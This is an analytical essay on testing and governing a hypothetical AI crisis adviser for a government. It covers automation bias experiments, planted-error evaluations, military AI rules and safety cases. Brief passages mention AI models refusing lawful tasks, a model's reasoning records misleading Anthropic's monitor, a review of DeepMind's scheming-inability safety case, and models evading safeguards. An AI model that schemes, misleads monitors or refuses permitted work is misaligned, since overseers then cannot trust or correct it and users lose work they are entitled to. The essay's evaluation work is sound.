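| Staff expected Maven to flag stale data | Can show that it does not, but not that staff think it does | Ask users what the software checks |
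| Preparation took minutes instead of hours | Counts the speed as a success | Run the same cases at both speeds |
| No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | Misses it | Run the exercise with the staff who will really be there |

Targets normally pass through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders, so several people had a chance to notice the error. If each of these five groups independently missed one wrong target in ten, only one wrong target in 100,000 would get through. But The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the military label stayed high at every stage. If all five groups trust the same database entry, the last four catch almost nothing that the first missed, and close to one wrong target in ten may get through. Evaluators should therefore plant errors at the start and count how many reach the end, instead of multiplying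 the groups' separate miss rates.

It is hard to say how much AI contributed. The wrong entry predated the war by years, and people working by hand from the same database might have approved the same target. But they would have struggled to prepare 1,000 targets so quickly, and someone with an hour to spend on the file might have looked at a recent photograph. Nobody has published how often the slower process led to a school being approved as a target, so we can't compare Maven's record with it.

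The crisis adviser could repeat this failure without making an error of its own. If an old entry lists a base for nuclear-capable missiles as a fuel depot, the adviser's summary will too. A test that checks summaries against their sources would mark that summary as correct.

A government can also learn about its barriers from real failures, but only if it shares what it finds. Within a week of the strike, two stages of review indicated that the United States was responsible. According to Cohen, by early July the military had not ordered the usual third stage, a full review of the intelligence. Central Command allowed only a few officers to see what investigators learned from interviews, although commanders still launching strikes could have used it. An American official replied that the independent investigation replaced the third stage. Either way, an evaluator of the crisis adviser should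 ask for access to the ministry's incident records before accepting the job.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Overreliance on military software is much older than language models. The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software classifies approaching objects and can fire on them while the crew supervises. On 23 March 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both crew members. The software had classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radars. On 2 April another battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

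A person could have stopped each launch. The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and that its training had focused on recognising general types of threat rather than identifying false alarms. A test that counted how often Patriot crews hit incoming missiles would have given high scores to the habits that killed the Tornado's crew.

The habit was more dangerous because friendly flights far outnumbered missile attacks. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, compared some 41,000 coalition aircraft flights with nine ballistic missile attacks. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms for nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. This is only an illustration, because not every flight passed near a Patriot battery. But a crew that trained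 almost entirely on missile attacks would have had little reason to expect any false alarms.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compared the Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system. They attributed differences in how much crews relied on the two systems largely to each service's doctrine and training. If they are right, a ministry cannot rely on another ministry's measurements of human review, even if both use the same model.

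### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, measured it with a simulated flight task. Some volunteers had a computer aid that was usually right, and all of them had other instruments that were always right. Users of the aid responded to about 59 per cent of the events it failed to point out, while volunteers without the aid responded to about 97 per cent of them. Most users followed the aid's recommendations even when the instruments contradicted them.

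In this task, the aid made people worse at noticing what it missed. The experiment could show this because the researchers decided in advance when the aid would fail and included a group that worked without it. A study of the aid's accuracy would have shown only that it was usually right.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) ran a much larger experiment on a military question, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Task difficulty, people's overconfidence and whether the researchers described the adviser as highly trained also mattered.

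This suggests that a short introductory course could make staff more likely to accept the crisis adviser's mistakes, by turning wary beginners into people who know a little. The evaluator can test the same officers before and after the course. The evaluator cannot take the adviser's miss rate from the study, because the participants were ordinary adults with no responsibility for the outcome, and because identifying a plane is easier to check than judging another government's intentions.

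Human reviewers also have weaknesses, which an AI adviser might make worse. *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age* (Slovic and Lin, 2020) applies findings from psychology to nuclear decisions. Concern for victims tends not to grow in proportion to their number, so a leader may react to 200,000 deaths much as to 20,000. When aims conflict, people also tend to choose the option that best serves the aim they find easiest to defend, which in a crisis is usually national security.

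An AI adviser that ranks options by military effect and lists expected deaths in a column of figures could strengthen both tendencies, even if every figure were correct. The evaluator can give half the officers this version and the other half a version that puts the human consequences first and describes them in words. If the two groups choose differently, the presentation is influencing their decisions, and someone accountable should deliberately choose how the options are presented.

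### Planted errors and a comparison group

*Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) explains why an evaluator cannot just wait for bad advice to be discovered. When encryption fails, the enemy reads the message and acts on it, so the user can eventually find out. But nobody can know what would have happened if a government had not gone to war, so wrong advice on that question may never be discovered. Planting errors avoids this problem because the evaluator knows which reports are false.

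Müller and colleagues focus mainly on integrators, the people who fit a new system into an existing organisation. They describe how American officials accidentally included a journalist in a Signal chat about a planned military operation in Yemen. The encryption worked, but a phone had stored the wrong number for a contact and nothing in place checked it. An integrator testing the crisis adviser should therefore follow a whole consultation, from the incoming reports to the minister's decision, with the officers who will do the work.

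Errors can enter in two places. The evaluator can plant one in the source material, such as an outdated record or a forged report, or in the adviser's draft, for example by merging two reports. A group working without AI can receive the first kind of error, but has no AI draft to contain the second. Three groups make both comparisons possible:

| Group | What the officers receive | What the result shows |
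|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Original reports and the AI draft | How the proposed process performs |
| Colleague | The same reports and draft, presented as a colleague's work | Whether officers check AI drafts less carefully |
| Unaided | Original reports only | How the present process performs |

The main result is the share of planted errors that reach the minister in each group. The evaluator needs about 430 cases in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a miss rate of 10 per cent from one of 5 per cent. A real crisis staff is unlikely to have enough officers for that, so the evaluator may have to recruit former staff.

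Cases reviewed by the same officer are not independent, because a careless officer will miss several errors. If 30 officers each review ten drafts with planted errors, and results within an officer are correlated at 0.1, the 300 cases give about as much information as 158 independent ones. Even if the officers miss nothing, the evaluator can conclude only that the miss rate is below about 2 per cent, twice the rate that the adviser's limit assumes.

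Time pressure has to resemble the real thing. The evaluator could find out how long officers took to review drafts in past emergencies, then run the exercise at several speeds, with interruptions and a senior official demanding an answer. Suppose it gave these invented results:

| Time to review a draft | Dangerous errors missed | Permitted rate for the adviser | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
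| 30 minutes | 3% | 1 in 300,000 | 900,000 |
| 10 minutes | 10% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million |
| 2 minutes | 40% | 1 in 4,000,000 | 12 million |

With these numbers, requiring officers to spend at least ten minutes on each draft would achieve as much as making the model four times more reliable. If the ministry expects officers to have only two minutes, the bottom row applies, regardless of what the procedures manual requires.

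The evaluator should also include correct drafts with alarming content, because an officer could catch every error by rejecting every draft. If officers reject a fifth of the true warnings, the review process has become dangerous because it can lead them to dismiss real threats. The evaluator should compare these results with those of staff working without the adviser, who might reject just as many true warnings or miss the warning signs altogether.

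### Why an exercise can flatter the reviewers

Officers in an exercise look for errors because they expect some. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images, much as airport screeners look for weapons. They missed about 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but about 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did.

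Dangerous errors from the crisis adviser would be far rarer than that. If ten officers share its 1,000 drafts a year, each will see a dangerous error about once in a century. Years of sound drafts will have taught them to trust it. An exercise in which every fifth draft is wrong will therefore probably underestimate how often officers miss errors, and the evaluator should treat the result as a best case.

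Rarer planted errors make a test more realistic but slower. At one error in 50 drafts, officers would have to read 15,000 drafts to encounter 300 errors. Airports have dealt with this by inserting false images of weapons into screeners' ordinary work and telling them afterwards. A ministry could similarly plant errors in routine peacetime summaries over several years. This would also keep officers alert.

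The 1979 alarm at NORAD, when a test scenario appeared on a live display, shows how such a test could go wrong. It is safer to run crisis scenarios on a separate copy of the system. When testers plant an error in routine work, the software should reveal it as soon as the officer approves the draft and block the draft from going any further. The planted text must also stay out of any database the adviser might later retrieve it from.

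A new safeguard needs the same test. After the Minab strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag signs that would disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies, but that does not show how many they missed. Staff who know the software checks for stale records may also check less themselves. To measure the overall effect, an evaluator could plant the same outdated records with the functions on and off, and count how many reach the commander each time.

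The description of the tested system also needs to include staffing. No test of Maven's software would have detected the cuts to Central Command's civilian-harm team. For the crisis adviser, the evaluator should record how many officers took part, what training they had and how long they were on shift, and repeat the exercise if the ministry later changes any of these.

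## Checking what existing rules require and who does the testing

A ministry short of time will probably run the tests that the rules require and postpone the others. So the evaluator has to find out, for each rule, whether it covers a system like the crisis adviser, what testing it requires and whether it is binding. The most detailed rules are American, and they bind only the Pentagon. If the adviser serves a president's or prime minister's staff, a defence ministry's rules may not apply to it, even when the options it drafts are military.

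### Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, not advice

The Pentagon rewrote Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2023. The directive requires testing whether a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and testing it again if machine learning changes how it behaves. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that a person can do this without controlling the weapon by hand, by studying the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates on its own.

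Three senior Pentagon officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before forces use it. Any of them can ask the deputy secretary to waive the review because of an "urgent military need". Since last December's defence act, the Pentagon has had to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days, giving its reasons and how long it expects the waiver to last.

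Much of this would suit the crisis adviser. For example, planting forged reports to see when its conclusions change is a test against an enemy who adapts. But Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, proposes targets or ranks courses of action. Maven, which staff used to prepare targets in the campaign that hit the Minab school, therefore needed none of these approvals under the directive. They attribute this omission to a mistaken belief that such software preserves human judgment because a person still authorises the force. The software has narrowed the choices by the time that person decides.

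They want the Pentagon to extend the directive to these systems. One named person would be accountable for each engagement in which AI proposed the target or recommended lethal force. People would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage. The Pentagon would also keep readable records of the models' reasoning and review whether the systems are legal as a "means or method of warfare".

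These proposals fit Maven better than the crisis adviser. A draft that recommends moving six ships involves no target and no engagement, so the proposals would make nobody accountable for it. Requiring careful review also doesn't establish how many errors careful reviewers miss. The reasoning records would help investigators after a failure, but they can mislead a program that checks the adviser, as they misled Anthropic's monitor.

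The directive may already have changed. On 5 June a presidential memorandum gave the defence secretary 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, so anyone who cites the directive should check the date on their copy and whether the current version still covers only weapons.

### A law that leaves out small systems

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, Congress's annual defence policy law, is broader than the directive because it covers AI models in general. It requires the Pentagon to form a team to write a standard method for assessing the models it uses, including testing procedures and performance standards. The method is due by 1 June 2027, and the Pentagon must assess all its "major" AI systems by 1 January 2028.

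Congress left the contents of those standards to the Pentagon and set no minimum performance. It also defined a major system as one with at least 500 users a year in the department. GenAI.mil and Maven far exceed that threshold, but a system used only by a crisis staff of 50 would not meet it, even at the Pentagon. Basumallik and colleagues warn that this definition could exclude some of the most powerful systems, which have few users and very high stakes. Counting users is a reasonable way to find the systems that cause the most ordinary errors, but a poor way to find tail risk.

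The timetable is also slow. The assessments are due 22 months after the war against Iran began, and Maven's underlying model changed within a few months this year. An assessment finished in late 2027 would describe the models in use at the time, and the act, as Basumallik and colleagues summarise it, sets no fixed schedule for repeating the assessment. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend paying for more testing in the meantime.

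Other orders push the department to move faster. The June memorandum gave it 120 days to revise its purchasing so that it can adopt the newest models quickly. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He may be right about a tool that drafts routine letters, but a system that advises in a crisis could at worst cause a war, which would probably do more harm than any delay in drafting options.

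### The unfinished bills for 2027

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved the strictest American text on AI and autonomous weapons, as part of its draft of the defence act for fiscal 2027. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the provisions. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, interrupt it and take manual control. The system would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon's operational test office would check that systems work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries", much as Directive 3000.09 already requires for weapons. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

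The same draft would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to ban in a separate bill. Neither ban would stop the crisis adviser from giving a leader a false summary, because the leader would still make the decision. The draft's other requirements mostly concern the use of force, so they too would apply more to target lists than to diplomatic options.

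The House bill would establish a programme to identify, track, analyse and fix AI problems throughout the Pentagon, from development to daily operation. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reports that the committee's version also included a framework for deploying new models faster. According to MeriTalk, the House kept the programme for fixing AI problems when it passed the bill in July.

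It would help evaluators if the final act covered near misses explicitly, as the Senate text does. If officers stop 99 of every 100 dangerous errors, a log of near misses would gain 99 entries for each entry in a log of errors that got through. Evaluators would therefore spot a new fault much sooner from the near-miss log, although neither log could include errors that nobody noticed.

None of this is law yet. The House vote was 216 to 212, while a Senate vote to begin debate on its own bill failed in July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Staff from the two armed services committees have since been negotiating a compromise. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, began the process for a Senate vote on a package that may include the defence bill, and the text might be ready that weekend. Some Democrats want it to cut off money for the war against Iran,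 according to *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill* (Richman, 2026).

If Congress does not finish the bills by 3 January 2027, they expire and the Democrats, who won both chambers in November, start again. The Senate's AI rules might survive, because they largely follow a bill that Jack Reed introduced with Chris Coons, and Reed is in line to chair the committee that writes the next draft.

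Gillibrand has also proposed a bill with the Republican senator Jim Banks, which would make AI companies report to the Pentagon. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, gives its main terms:

| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Pentagon issues the reporting regulations | 180 days after the bill becomes law |
| Company reports a security incident, such as stolen model weights | 72 hours after discovery |
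| Company reports a material flaw or worrying behaviour by a model | 7 days after finding that it is material |
| Company certifies that its earlier information is still accurate | at least every 90 days |

The senators introduced the bill in October, and it is not law. It would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. Their reports would include cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without prompting. An evaluator could use these reports to choose new tests, since a flaw in the vendor's general model may also be in the adviser. But the seven days begin only when the company has determined that the problem is material, and a crisis could be over by then. A small contractor that builds the adviser on another company's model might also fall below the $100 million threshold.

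### Who would do the testing

The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether equipment works with real users under realistic conditions. Congress created it in 1983 so that someone other than the armed services, which want their new equipment, would judge the tests. The Senate draft would assign it to test autonomous and AI systems, but this year's Pentagon budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. Hegseth had already ordered its staff reduced to 46 people in May 2025.

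Congress has not enacted the cut. A stopgap law keeps the Pentagon at 2026 funding levels until 11 December, and the full 2027 budget is still unsettled. The office looks small for the work even at its current size. All 46 people would need more than five weeks to mark by hand the 300,000 test answers from one version of the crisis adviser.

Most of the other testers have a stake in the result. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer leads the team that will assess models and must also run a task force that promotes wider use of AI. Under the Banks–Gillibrand bill, companies would report on their own products. However, these testers know the systems best and already have access to classified networks. A workable compromise would let them run the large automated tests, while an independent office writes the scenarios, keeps them secret until the day of the test and reads the worst answers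 itself.

### Limits set by a vendor

Vendors can restrict the use of their models by contract, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the main test of how far such limits hold. Anthropic kept its two restrictions, on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. When talks failed, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which restricted the use of Claude by both the Pentagon and defence contractors.

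The Pentagon argues that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms of service exclude battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Michael argued that because most of the department's suppliers work on weapons, software they cannot use for that work is a risk. The government also argued in court that Anthropic could manipulate its software, and cited times when Claude had refused tasks.

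Anthropic argues that the government punished it for speaking publicly about AI safety. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, Anthropic argued in its October request for a rehearing that the judges had read a law meant for hostile foreign actors so broadly that it could apply to any contractor, and that the Pentagon had followed no procedure before designating the company. The two sides also describe the restrictions differently. Michael's list is much broader than the two uses over which the talks reportedly broke down.

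The courts have split over the two designations. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that one violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see a national-security risk in keeping Claude in its systems (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and on 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Michael said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

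Part of the appeals court's reasoning about Anthropic would apply to any company that supplies its own model. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) explains that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court still found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. A ministry that shares this concern should therefore have the right to refuse updates from all its suppliers, and should test each update before accepting it.

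Refusals need testing too, because a model that declines a lawful request in the middle of a crisis has also failed. The evaluator can include requests close to the vendor's limits and count how often the adviser refuses. But neither of Anthropic's two conditions would have restricted the crisis adviser, which doesn't fire weapons or monitor citizens. The dispute also suggests that a vendor's limits last only as long as the customer accepts them, since the Pentagon moved Maven to other companies' models within months.

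### Britain, NATO and the European Union

Britain's Ministry of Defence has a broader rule than the American directive. Joint Service Publication 936, issued in November 2024, covers AI throughout defence, including systems that only advise. Project teams must assess a system's ethical risks, test it and monitor it in service, and each major part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. The publication binds the ministry's staff, and suppliers through their contracts. It sets no maximum failure rate, and it would not cover a crisis staff in the Cabinet Office.

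NATO's members agreed on principles for military AI in 2021. Under the reliability principle, each application should have a well-defined use, and its users should test it within that use throughout its life. This rule would help with the crisis adviser, because staff could easily go from asking it for summaries to asking it what to do. But the principles are a political commitment, and each government decides how to carry them out.

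The EU's AI Act is binding, but it exempts AI that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exemption would almost certainly cover the crisis adviser. It might not cover a foreign ministry's ordinary drafting tool, but diplomacy is not on the act's list of high-risk uses, which carry the strictest testing duties. Software that sorts job applications is on that list, so it faces heavier obligations under the act than software that advises a government on a missile alert.

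### Nuclear pledges and international texts

At least four of the nine nuclear-armed states have pledged to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The pledges differ in how far they apply to AI systems that advise on those decisions. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" them. China's joint statement with the United States in November 2024 covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

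The first promise may cover the crisis adviser, because a summary that a leader reads an hour before deciding is arguably part of "informing" the decision. But an officer could satisfy that promise by glancing at the draft for two minutes, and a leader who personally orders a strike after reading a false summary breaks none of these pledges. The pledges don't require testing, and no inspector checks compliance.

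China's stated position on military AI is similar in tone. In 2021 China urged governments at the United Nations to keep weapons under human control and not to use AI to pursue absolute military advantage. An outsider can't learn from such statements how the Chinese armed forces test their systems.

The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI in December 2024, affirming that international law applies throughout a system's life. A year later it adopted one on AI in nuclear command and control, although several nuclear-armed states voted against it. Neither resolution binds governments.

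The closest international match to an evaluator's list comes from REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea started. The text from the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, encourages risk assessments, robust testing, training and clear chains of command. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed it, and the United States and China did not. About 60 countries had endorsed the text from the previous summit, held in Seoul in 2024. The A Coruña text is voluntary, as is the American-led declaration of 2023, which counts decision-support systems as military AI and calls for rigorous testing of them.

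### Rules compared with evaluation steps

In the table, "Partly" means that a rule either covers only some of the step or mentions the step but leaves most of it to whoever applies the rule.

| Rule | Does it bind? | Hazard tracing | Maximum failure rate | Realistic testing | Human review | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, for Pentagon weapons | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
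| US defence act, fiscal 2026 | Yes, for Pentagon systems with 500 or more users | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| Senate draft, fiscal 2027 | Not law | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| House bill, fiscal 2027 | Not law | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Not law | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| JSP 936 | Yes, for Britain's defence ministry | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NATO principles | Political commitment | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
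| EU AI Act | Yes, but exempts military and national-security uses | No | No | No | No | No |
| Nuclear pledges | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| REAIM text, 2026 | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |

None of the rules in the table sets a maximum failure rate. They cover hazard tracing only partially, and MIL-STD-882E fills that gap only for accidents. Several rules require human review, but none limits how many errors reviewers may miss. A ministry could write a maximum failure rate into its vendor contract, and require a new test after every update, without waiting for legislation. It would have to set the limit on errors missed by its own reviewers itself.

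## Deciding whether to deploy, restrict or refuse

The evaluator now has a limit for the crisis adviser, test results for the model and the staff, and a list of questions that no test could settle. None of the rules covers how to turn these into a decision. Engineers in other dangerous industries use a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Writing the argument out lets sceptics check it for steps that fail.

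### What a safety case contains

A safety case starts from a claim, for example that a reactor's cooling pumps will keep running after a power cut. The evidence might be ten years of test records. The argument connects the two by explaining why pumps that ran in the tests would also run in a real power cut. A defeater is a doubt that would break this connection if true, for instance that all the backup generators draw on one fuel tank. Whoever writes the case has to list the defeaters and either answer each one or admit that it is still open.

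*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. The car industry and healthcare have since adopted it. It suits regulators who set a goal and leave the operator to show how to meet it. The known danger is "paper safety", where the document only confirms a decision that managers have already made.

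AI developers have borrowed the method since about 2024. Feakins and colleagues complain that developers mostly use it to argue that a finished model is safe because testers found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, with testing as one step among many. A ministry that buys the crisis adviser cannot change how the vendor trained the model. But it designs the process around the model, including which reports go in and who checks the output, so most of its safety case has to rest on that process.

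Outside reviewers can find many problems in a safety argument even with little access. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, because it lacked the stealth and awareness of its situation to do so. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers describe spending about a day a week on this argument for three months. They found that DeepMind had not defined severe harm or explained whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few research teams or by Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also found that severe harm does not require stealth. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. The crisis adviser's false summary would also be a plain mistake.

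The Pentagon's AI office has worked on a military version of the safety case. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same overall claim for every system, that within its defined scope it will do what it should "without introducing unacceptable risks" for as long as it is in service. Each programme decides which risks are unacceptable. A system counts as assured once the "relevant stakeholders" are confident enough to accept the claim. If those stakeholders are the people who ordered the system, it could pass without persuading any sceptics. The adviser's safety case should therefore put a number on the risk, and someone outside the crisis staff should have to accept it.

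### A safety case for the crisis adviser

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that a system is safe from claims that it is safe under stated conditions. The adviser needs a conditional claim that this version adds at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year if the national crisis staff consult it at most 1,000 times a year. That limit is the product of 1,000 consultations, a 1 in 100,000 chance of a dangerous error in each, and a 1 in 100 chance that the error gets past the staff. The argument depends on four assumptions.

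| Assumption | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser makes at most one dangerous error in 100,000 consultations | 300,000 different cases without one | A real crisis produces reports unlike any in the test |
| The staff stop 99 per cent of dangerous errors | Officers caught all 300 planted errors | The officers knew it was an exercise and had plenty of time |
| The staff consult the adviser at most 1,000 times a year | The software counts and stops at 1,000 | A minister orders the cap lifted in a long crisis |
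| The staff use the version that the evaluator tested | The ministry controls every update | The vendor changes a filter outside the model |

The ministry can deal with the last two defeaters through its contract and its own procedures. The safety case fails on the first, because there is no record of crises that could show unfamiliar reports are rare enough. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, which oversees the industry that safety cases came from, has similarly warned that engineers can hardly analyse the hazards of an AI system in a nuclear plant when nobody has specified how it should behave.

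Exercises at crisis speed can partly answer the second defeater. But the two doubts are linked, because an unfamiliar crisis that confuses the adviser will also rush the officer. Even if they were independent, an evaluator who is 95 per cent confident in each of two results would be only about 90 per cent confident that both are right. The case for this use has therefore not succeeded, although that doesn't show that the adviser is dangerous.

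### Changing the use to fit the evidence

When testing cannot reach the required error rate, the ministry can loosen the requirement without accepting more risk. It has to use the adviser less and check it more. Suppose the staff may consult it only 100 times a year, and a second, independent barrier stops 90 per cent of the dangerous errors that the first one misses. The permitted error rate is then

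0.0001 ÷ (100 × 0.01 × 0.1) = 0.001, or one in 1,000

By the rule of three, about 3,000 clean trials are enough to support it.

| Use of the adviser | Errors that get past the barriers | Permitted error rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 consultations, one barrier | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 100 consultations, two barriers that fail on the same errors | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
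| 100 consultations, two independent barriers | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| As above, but the first barrier is at crisis strength | 1 in 40 | 1 in 25,000 | 75,000 |

An officer could mark 3,000 answers by hand in 100 hours, which would avoid relying on a second model that may share the adviser's blind spots. The hypothetical adviser, which makes one dangerous error in 10,000 consultations, would get through such a test without a dangerous error 74 per cent of the time.

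If both barriers fail on the same errors, the second adds nothing. The permitted rate drops to one in 10,000, the test grows to 30,000 trials, and the same adviser would pass only about one time in 20. Most real barriers share some failures but not all. If half the errors the first barrier misses are of a kind the second always misses, the permitted rate is one in 5,500 and the test needs about 16,500 trials.

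A colleague who rereads a draft after the first officer has approved it is unlikely to be independent. A better check is to have someone who has not seen the draft summarize the original reports in two sentences, and then to compare that summary with the draft. To measure how well this barrier works, the evaluator needs dangerous errors that the first officer missed. Thirty are enough if the second reader catches them all. If the first officer misses one error in 100, collecting 30 misses would take about 3,000 planted errors. Rushed officers miss far more, so the evaluator could collect the 30 from an exercise with a two-minute limit, although those errors may be easier to spot than the ones that get past a careful reader.

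Cutting consultations from 1,000 to 100 raises the permitted rate tenfold only if the 900 the ministry drops were as dangerous as the 100 it keeps. In an average year only about 20 of the 1,000 take place during a crisis, and those carry most of the risk, so cutting 900 routine questions about trade delegations would barely reduce the danger.

### Limits on scope, data and people

CSET groups the limits on military decision-support systems under scope, data and the interaction between people and machines. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) give a longer version of this framework in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*. They recall King Croesus, who attacked Persia after an oracle told him that he would destroy a great empire if he did, and who destroyed his own.

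Probasco and colleagues point out that narrow tools are easier to test. A program that works out which ground a sniper can see from a given spot either gets it right or doesn't. Some companies have demonstrated chatbots as something close to an all-purpose "battle buddy", which users will apply to tasks nobody has tested. The ministry could replace the crisis adviser's open text box with a short menu, such as "summarise this report" or "draft a reply to this message". The menu should leave out forecasts of what another government will do. Probasco and colleagues also say that few combat models that aren't based on physics have been adequately validated.

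Data limits control what the adviser reads. Systems that predicted shopping and traffic well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits, and a crisis would cause the same failure in a model trained on peacetime reports. *Technology and tactics* (Assaad and Williams, 2026) describes an imagined system that advises on going to war. Its sensors and news sources report with different delays, so a single recommendation can mix facts from several moments. The adviser's worst error is similar, because it merges two reports into one false story. Software that gave the adviser only one report at a time, with the time of writing attached, would prevent that error in summaries and would be a better remedy than another 100,000 tests.

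CSET recommends thorough training, regular certification of units, and formal examinations for anyone involved in lethal operations. The crisis staff don't fire weapons, so the examination requirement would not strictly apply to them, but they should take an exam anyway. It could give them ten minutes to check each of ten drafts, with an unknown number of errors planted among them.

The ministry has to set these limits itself, because a vendor that has agreed to "any lawful use" of its product can do little if staff start using it for something else. Defense One reported that the Pentagon's January strategy orders officials to put that language into its AI contracts within 180 days.

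### Five possible decisions

Refusal is right when the safety case fails even for a reduced use. Assaad and Williams say that a review must be able to end in refusal, partly because it may be impossible to test advice on going to war realistically until a government acts on it. The AI Now Institute goes further and favours a moratorium on all military uses. The main risk of refusing is that staff turn to something worse. If officers already have a general chatbot on their desks, some will paste reports into it during a crisis, with no cap and no second reader. A ministry that refuses the adviser therefore also needs a rule about general chatbots.

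Restricting the adviser to peacetime analysis would keep most of the time savings, because most consultations happen when there is no crisis. Officers would also have days instead of minutes to notice a mistake. The difficulty is deciding when peacetime has ended. Staff will not want to give up a familiar tool on the day their workload triples, so access should end automatically when something outside their control changes, such as the armed forces' alert level. They should also practise working without the adviser, or they will be slower after losing it than they were before they had it.

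The ministry could keep using the adviser in a crisis but withhold warning data from it. Reports of launches, radar tracks and satellite detections would reach officers and ministers in their original form, and the adviser would draft only letters, proposals for talks and lists of options. This would keep the warning sources independent of each other, and that independence makes two alarms much more convincing than one. It would not correct any bias towards force in the adviser's advice. Officers may also type the alarm into a request themselves. The evaluator can test for this by staging a false alarm in an exercise and counting the requests that mention it.

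Staged deployment usually begins with a period in which the adviser runs alongside the staff and nobody acts on its drafts. A few officers then use it for routine work, and more join later. This fits with SIPRI's report that states are adopting more iterative procurement of military AI. Each stage can reveal things that a test cannot, such as whether officers stop opening the original reports after a month. No stage can measure how often rare errors occur, though. A clean year of 1,000 consultations shows only that the rate is below about one in 330, and a ministry should not treat even two clean years as proof that the adviser is safe. Deployments also tend to move forward through the stages and not back, so each stage should end on a fixed date unless the evaluator approves the next.

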